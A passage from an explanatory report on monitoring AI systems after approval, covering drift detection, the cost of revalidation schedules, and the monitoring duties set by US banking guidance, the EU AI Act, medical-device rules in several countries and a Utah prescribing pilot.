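Suppose the provider updates the judge, and the judge starts flagging 9% of right answers. The share of flagged answers rises to 14.7%, and the formula gives an error rate of 12.9%. The lender would look for a fault in a system that hadn't changed. An update that made the judge more lenient would be worse, since it could hide a real rise in errors.

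The lender can detect this by keeping a few hundred old messages with the first model's original answers and staff's verdicts on them. Because the stored answers don't change, any shift in the judge's ratings of them must come from the judge or its prompt. Staff should include plenty of wrong answers, because a random sample of 300 would contain only about 24, too few to measure how many errors the judge catches. They also need to add recent examples periodically, since a judge that still rates last year's answers accurately may misjudge answers to messages about a new hardship policy.

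## Why approval is followed by continuing duties

Every check described so far costs money, and an organisation that has already paid for testing before approval may see little reason to keep paying. The argument that it should has three premises:

1. Approval rests on evidence about past conditions.
2. Conditions change, and nobody knows in advance how fast.
3. A system that has become less accurate usually gives no sign of it.

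If all three are true, the evidence behind an approval can go out of date without anyone noticing, so an organisation that still relies on the system needs fresh evidence.

### How well the premises hold

Even the best evidence describes the past. The MASAI trial of breast screening, for example, stopped enrolling women in 2022.

The speed of change varies widely. EuroSCORE's overprediction of surgical deaths roughly doubled over a decade, while a faulty web form can spoil a lender's decisions in a day. In the seven-hospital test of D3M, performance hardly changed in about four years. Any fixed expiry date for approval would therefore come too late for some systems and needlessly early for others.

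People tend to notice failures that create extra work, but tend not to notice a missing warning or a good borrower who was refused. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about too many sepsis alerts, but if drift had made the model miss patients instead, there would have been no alert to complain about. ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, asks hospitals and clinicians to report errors involving AI tools and investigates the reports, but such a network will mostly collect failures that somebody noticed.

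The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many of the faults were there from the start. But many of the devices were new, so there had been little time for later recalls.

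The arguments so far don't show that the law should require monitoring. A lender already has a motive to find risk scores that are too low, because it loses money when those borrowers default. It has much less motive to find scores that are too high, because the people it wrongly refuses never appear in its repayment records. Those people can't check the model either. The case for a legal duty is therefore stronger where errors harm people who can't detect them than where the organisation bears the loss itself.

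### Periodic revalidation as a cheaper alternative

Someone could accept all three premises and still prefer a thorough annual retest to continuous monitoring. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for the US standards agency NIST had not settled this either, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

The answer depends on what delay costs. Suppose, as before, that checking a payslip costs the lender 25, and that the error rate doubles once every two years, costing 20,000 a week until someone finds it. If the doubling can begin at any time, a yearly retest finds it after 26 weeks on average. The weekly figures below come from the CUSUM with an alarm limit of 5.

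| Schedule | Yearly cost of checks | Average delay | Yearly cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 payslips once a year | 12,500 | 26 weeks | 260,000 | 272,500 |
| 500 payslips every quarter | 50,000 | 6.5 weeks | 65,000 | 115,000 |
| 100 payslips every week | 130,000 | 2.3 weeks | 22,900 | 152,900 |

False alarms would add less than 5,000 a year to any of these totals. The quarterly retest costs the least, because the weekly checks cost more in phone calls than they save by being faster. But if the doubled error rate cost 60,000 a week, the weekly checks would be cheapest, at about 199,000 compared with 245,000 for the quarterly retest. The yearly retest costs the most in both cases.

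Supporters of periodic revalidation are therefore right that a continuing duty doesn't require constant measurement, at least for checks that need labels. But the lender should still check every day for empty fields or a jump in refusals, because this takes almost no effort once the software exists.

### The burden on small organisations

An organisation needs about the same number of cases to measure an error rate however many it handles. The quarterly retest costs 50,000 a year whether a lender receives 12,000 applications or 1.2 million, which is about 4.17 per application for the small lender and 0.04 for the large one. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an analysis by the US law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that rules covering a product's whole life are creating barriers to entry and concentrating the market for healthcare AI. 24x7 Magazine reports that the American Hospital Association is concerned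 about limits on adoption in rural and safety-net hospitals, although the association also thinks existing device rules don't fully account for drift.

The Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) proposes concentrating monitoring on devices that have unpredictable output and could seriously harm patients, and leaving the rest to general device-safety processes. Limiting monitoring by potential harm makes sense, but limiting it by unpredictability is riskier if "unpredictable" means that the same input can give different outputs. EuroSCORE was a fixed formula that always gave the same output for the same input, and it still went badly out of date.

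A better reply is that forty small lenders using the same payslip model could pool their checks and split the cost, as long as someone also looks for differences between the lenders.

### Alarm fatigue and duties that nobody enforces

A duty to monitor can also produce alerts that staff learn to ignore, since a badly set monitor may give a false alarm nearly every day. Better alert limits solve much of this problem, but the wording of the duty also matters. If an inspector checks only whether the lender investigated every alert, the lender can comply by setting its limits so high that it never gets one. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this danger as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people are judged by it. A safer rule would require the lender to be able to detect a harm of a given size within a given time, such as a doubled error rate within three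 months, and let it choose the method.

Critics can also point out that many organisations already neglect monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment. That review looked at gaps in reporting, so some makers may monitor their products without publishing a plan. ArentFox Schiff cites a December 2025 survey in which 84% of responding healthcare organisations had an AI governance committee, but having a committee doesn't guarantee that an organisation measures error rates.

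An unenforced duty has some value, since a risk manager can use it to justify a budget, but it protects patients and borrowers only weakly, particularly when the only organisation that sees the results is the one that bad results would harm. Rao and colleagues record a participant asking how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when so many compliance failures occur. Publishing the results, or having an outside body hold the data, would answer this concern more convincingly than another rule about paperwork.

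### Monitoring as an excuse for weak testing

Regulators may approve a system on limited evidence because they expect monitoring to catch problems later. The evidence is often limited already. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports on a study that found only three of more than 1,300 cleared devices had been evaluated for their effect on patient outcomes.

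Monitoring can't make up for weak evidence at approval. Most checks compare a system's current results with its earlier ones, so software that never helped patients could pass them for years. These checks also need a reliable baseline. A hospital that doesn't know how many pneumonia cases its software originally caught can't tell whether it now catches fewer. It therefore makes sense to require good evidence both at approval and afterward.

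US banking regulators accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before finishing validation, if it explains the model's limitations to the people concerned and considers controls such as restricting the model's use. Any restrictions must actually limit how the bank uses the model, because the bank doesn't yet know how often the model is wrong.

### The rules side by side

The main rules differ in whom they cover, and some have not yet taken effect.

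| Rule | Whom it covers | Duty after approval | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banking guidance, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Monitor each model according to its importance (advisory) | Since April 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Run a monitoring system based on a written plan | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
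| US medical-device rules | Device makers | Collect feedback, handle complaints and correct faults | Now |
| British medical-device rules | Device makers | Follow a surveillance plan and report serious incidents | Since June 2025 |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Monitor models, including AI models, throughout their use | From May 2027 |

### US banking

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that US banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Like SR 11-7, SR 26-2 calls for ongoing monitoring, which means evaluating whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions may have changed. If results fall outside the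 bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

The amount of monitoring depends on a model's materiality, which combines its exposure (how much business depends on it) with its purpose. A bank that tries out a payslip model on 1% of its loans could reasonably class the model as immaterial, but it should still monitor the model's performance and know what would make it material, such as using it on every loan. The regulators expect the same principles to apply to purchased models, even when the vendor won't disclose its code or data.

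The regulators also say that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they add that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that stopped monitoring an important model would therefore be taking a legal risk, but a regulator might find it hard to object until something had gone wrong, months after monitoring would have been most useful.

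The guidance would leave gaps for the lender in the running example. The loan and payslip models meet its definition of a model, but the lender's assets are probably far below $30 billion. The language model that sorts borrowers' messages is outside the guidance whatever the lender's size, because the regulators excluded generative AI as too new and fast-changing. They expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools themselves, so the lender would have the least guidance for the one system that an outside company can change overnight.

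According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and repeated that the OCC doesn't require community banks to validate their models every year.

### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act legally requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use that data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider is usually the company that developed the system, and a lender that builds its own credit-scoring model counts as one. The effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. A bank may build these checks into the plans it already has under financial law if this gives equivalent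 protection. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current wording.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment also dropped a binding template for monitoring plans. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the high-risk rules first apply.

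Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a page from a legislation tracker, lists Article 72 as applying to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. The amendment left the article's start date unchanged, but the sections that define high-risk systems and set the requirements a provider has to check against start later. The duty therefore probably has little practical effect yet.

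A more lasting weakness is the exemption for older systems. If a system is already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, its operators come under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 and never changes it could avoid Article 72 indefinitely, even though the model will go out of date as the economy changes. The exemption also gives the bank a reason to put off a redesign when its own monitoring shows that one is needed.

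Article 73 adds deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A provider generally has 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, or 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for the most widespread cases. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A provider that doesn't know its system is failing has no deadline to meet, so the monitoring required by Article 72 is important.

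### Medical devices in the United States

*FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) explains that the FDA developed its rules around devices that stay the same after approval. The rules are a poor fit for software that learns from new data, because a significant change can require a new application. The FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans, on which it issued guidance in December 2024. In its original application, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Precision for Medicine, a company that advises device makers, contrasts this approach with freezing a model at launch.

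For example, the maker of the pneumonia software could state in its plan that it may adjust the software's threshold when a hospital installs a new X-ray machine. It might commit to testing the new threshold on 1,000 labelled images from that machine and releasing it only if the software still catches at least 80% of pneumonia cases. Such a plan makes repairs faster and keeps them within agreed limits. But the plan is optional, and it permits updates without requiring the maker to look for drift.

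Device makers argue that their existing duties already cover the monitoring of AI devices. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes a trade group's list of these duties, which include monitoring feedback, handling complaints, controlling faulty products and making improvements. The makers are right that these general duties already apply to AI devices, but a process that starts with complaints will be slow to find a model that has begun to miss sick patients. The process would also need to check random samples of the model's answers.

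The FDA is now paying for some independent measurement. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results in public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so the results won't be available soon. Yesil describes a nationwide, real-time system. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, was more modest in *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026). He spoke of helping to develop a way to evaluate devices and gave no timetable.

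The project could still address two of the objections above, because it pools data, which helps hospitals that have too few cases of their own, and gives the results to someone other than the maker. It doesn't add any enforcement power. Hospitals that volunteer may also be better at monitoring than those that don't, in which case the dashboards would make AI devices in general look better than they are.

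Further rules are likely. The FDA has put AI among its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In August, the agency also asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are on the market (FDA, 2026).

### Britain and Canada

Great Britain strengthened its rules for all medical devices on 16 June 2025. Makers now need a surveillance plan for each device and have 15 days instead of 30 to report most serious incidents. The rules cover AI software that counts as a medical device, but they don't prescribe any test for drift. Authorities may also limit the approval itself for some AI tools. Yesil's site reports draft guidance that would give five tools for prostate-cancer imaging a two-year trial period in the National Health Service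 instead of full adoption. Use would then end unless someone produced new evidence, whereas it normally continues by default.

Canada's banking regulator published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and the guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. Like the US guidance, it calls for institutions to match their effort to a model's risk. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, so the guideline would probably cover the language model that sorts borrowers' messages if the lender were a federally regulated Canadian institution.

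### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying a form of approval in which human review loosens in stages. Becker's Hospital Review described the scheme in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample.

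If physicians find no wrong prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without an error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. This is reasonable evidence for a low-risk treatment but far too weak for a drug that could kill someone.

The scheme is a good answer to the worry that monitoring excuses weak testing, because a doctor protects the first 100 patients while the evidence accumulates. However, it counts patients rather than time, so a popular service could reach its 500th patient within weeks, before the season has changed or new kinds of patient have heard about it. From then on, safety depends on the weekly sample. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rose to 5%, they would have a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week. If it rose to only 1%, they would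 need more than five weeks on average to see one. The physicians also judge whether a prescription was appropriate, which they can learn sooner than whether the patient's skin improved.

### What is still missing

NIST's report by Rao and colleagues is the fullest account of the obstacles to monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants from government, companies and universities. It focuses particularly on generative AI. Because it records what practitioners said, it can't show how common each problem is.

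Participants said there were no trusted standards for monitoring. Many didn't know what to measure, how to set a baseline, how large a deviation should trigger action, or what action to take. Vendors sell many monitoring tools, but one participant asked whether anyone had assessed them. Few studies test these tools in live use. Choosing a measure is difficult partly because the right one depends on the use. A hospital and a lender could both track calibration, but the hospital may care most about missed patients and the lender about scores near 10%.

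Organisations also have too little access to the systems they buy, and developers know too little about how customers use them. Suppose a vendor sells a payslip model to 40 lenders, and each lender checks 50 payslips a quarter. If the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a single lender can't reliably detect the change from so few cases. Together, the lenders would find about 200 errors instead of 100, too big a gap to be chance. But the lenders may not share their results, and the vendor, which knows when it last changed the model, has none of the labels from these checks. Privacy law and trade secrets can prevent sharing even when everyone would benefit.

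People also disagree about who should do the monitoring. Workshop participants asked who was responsible for it, who should fix faults, and who could act on findings. The rules differ too. The EU puts the main duty on the provider, which may depend on its customers for data. US banking regulators expect the bank to monitor a vendor's model. In US hospitals, the maker has the formal duties, although the hospital is the one treating patients. Without an agreement, each side could reasonably assume that the other is checking, so a buyer should specify who will monitor the system in the contract before using it.

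Cost and weak incentives remain obstacles even where responsibilities are clear. Participants described a shortage of qualified staff, pressure to release products quickly, and few rewards for reporting incidents. One said that building monitoring tools requires customers' support, because customers otherwise have no reason to pay for the extra feature.

### What a monitoring plan should name

Much of this disagreement can be settled in advance for a single system by writing a plan. The table shows what a plan for the payslip model might contain.

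| The plan names | Example for the payslip model |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of lending operations, with a risk analyst from another team reviewing the results |
| Measures | Errors in 500 randomly chosen payslips each quarter, and the daily counts of deferrals and empty fields |
| Thresholds | Investigate at 35 errors in 500, and send every payslip to staff at 50 |
| Deadlines | One working day to investigate a data fault, and two weeks to finish each quarterly check |
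| Power to switch off | The duty manager at any hour, with only the head of risk able to restart the model |

The owner should be a named person rather than a committee, so that there is someone to contact when a problem arises. US banking regulators recommend "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. The head of lending may be reluctant to report a fault that will slow down lending, so someone else should see the same figures.

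For thresholds, Dolin and colleagues propose two formal tests. One asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount since approval, and the other asks whether it is now below a fixed minimum. If M₀ is the accuracy at approval, M₁ the current accuracy, τ the tolerated fall and m the minimum, the system fails when there is strong evidence that:

M₀ − M₁ > τ, or M₁ < m

Suppose a hospital's software was 90% accurate at approval, and the plan allows accuracy to fall by up to three percentage points and sets a minimum of 85%. If accuracy drops to 86%, it has fallen too far but is still above the minimum. The plan should therefore state what happens when each limit is breached. The hospital might investigate if accuracy falls by more than three points, and stop using the software if it falls below 85%.

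Dolin and colleagues want these tests to become standard because they have known error rates, unlike occasional checks by clinicians. They also prefer them to models that keep updating themselves, which are hard to audit because the version in use keeps changing. However, both tests treat the system as sound unless the data show otherwise, so an organisation that collects very little data will nearly always pass. With 50 labelled cases and a 5% significance level, the hospital would miss a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% about seven times in ten.

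A regulator could reverse the burden of proof and require evidence that accuracy is still above 87%. With 50 cases, software that was still 90% accurate would pass only about one time in nine. It would need about 720 cases to have an 80% chance of passing. Collecting that many is expensive, but the hospital or the maker would then bear the consequences of missing evidence instead of the patients. A cheaper compromise is to set the minimum sample size in the plan and treat a missed check as a failed one. For example, if the lender hasn't finished its quarterly check within two weeks of the deadline, staff handle every payslip until it has.

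Deadlines should reflect the harm that can happen in the meantime, which is why the example allows only one working day for a data fault. The plan should also require staff to save a copy of the model and its recent inputs before they repair anything, or they may never learn what went wrong.

Schabacker urged hospitals to decide who has the authority to intervene before they introduce an AI tool. Health Data Management divides this authority into three powers: to override a single decision, to suspend the system across a unit, and to declare it safe to use again. The power to suspend should belong to someone who is always on duty and who won't be punished for a false alarm. Restarting can wait for approval from a more senior person who has seen evidence of the repair. Hospitals can run drills to check whether the arrangement works at night.

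The plan must also cover the work the system was doing. If the duty manager switches off the payslip model, the lender's staff can check less than a quarter of the payslips that arrive each day. The lender therefore needs to know beforehand which extra staff it can call on and what it will tell applicants who have to wait.
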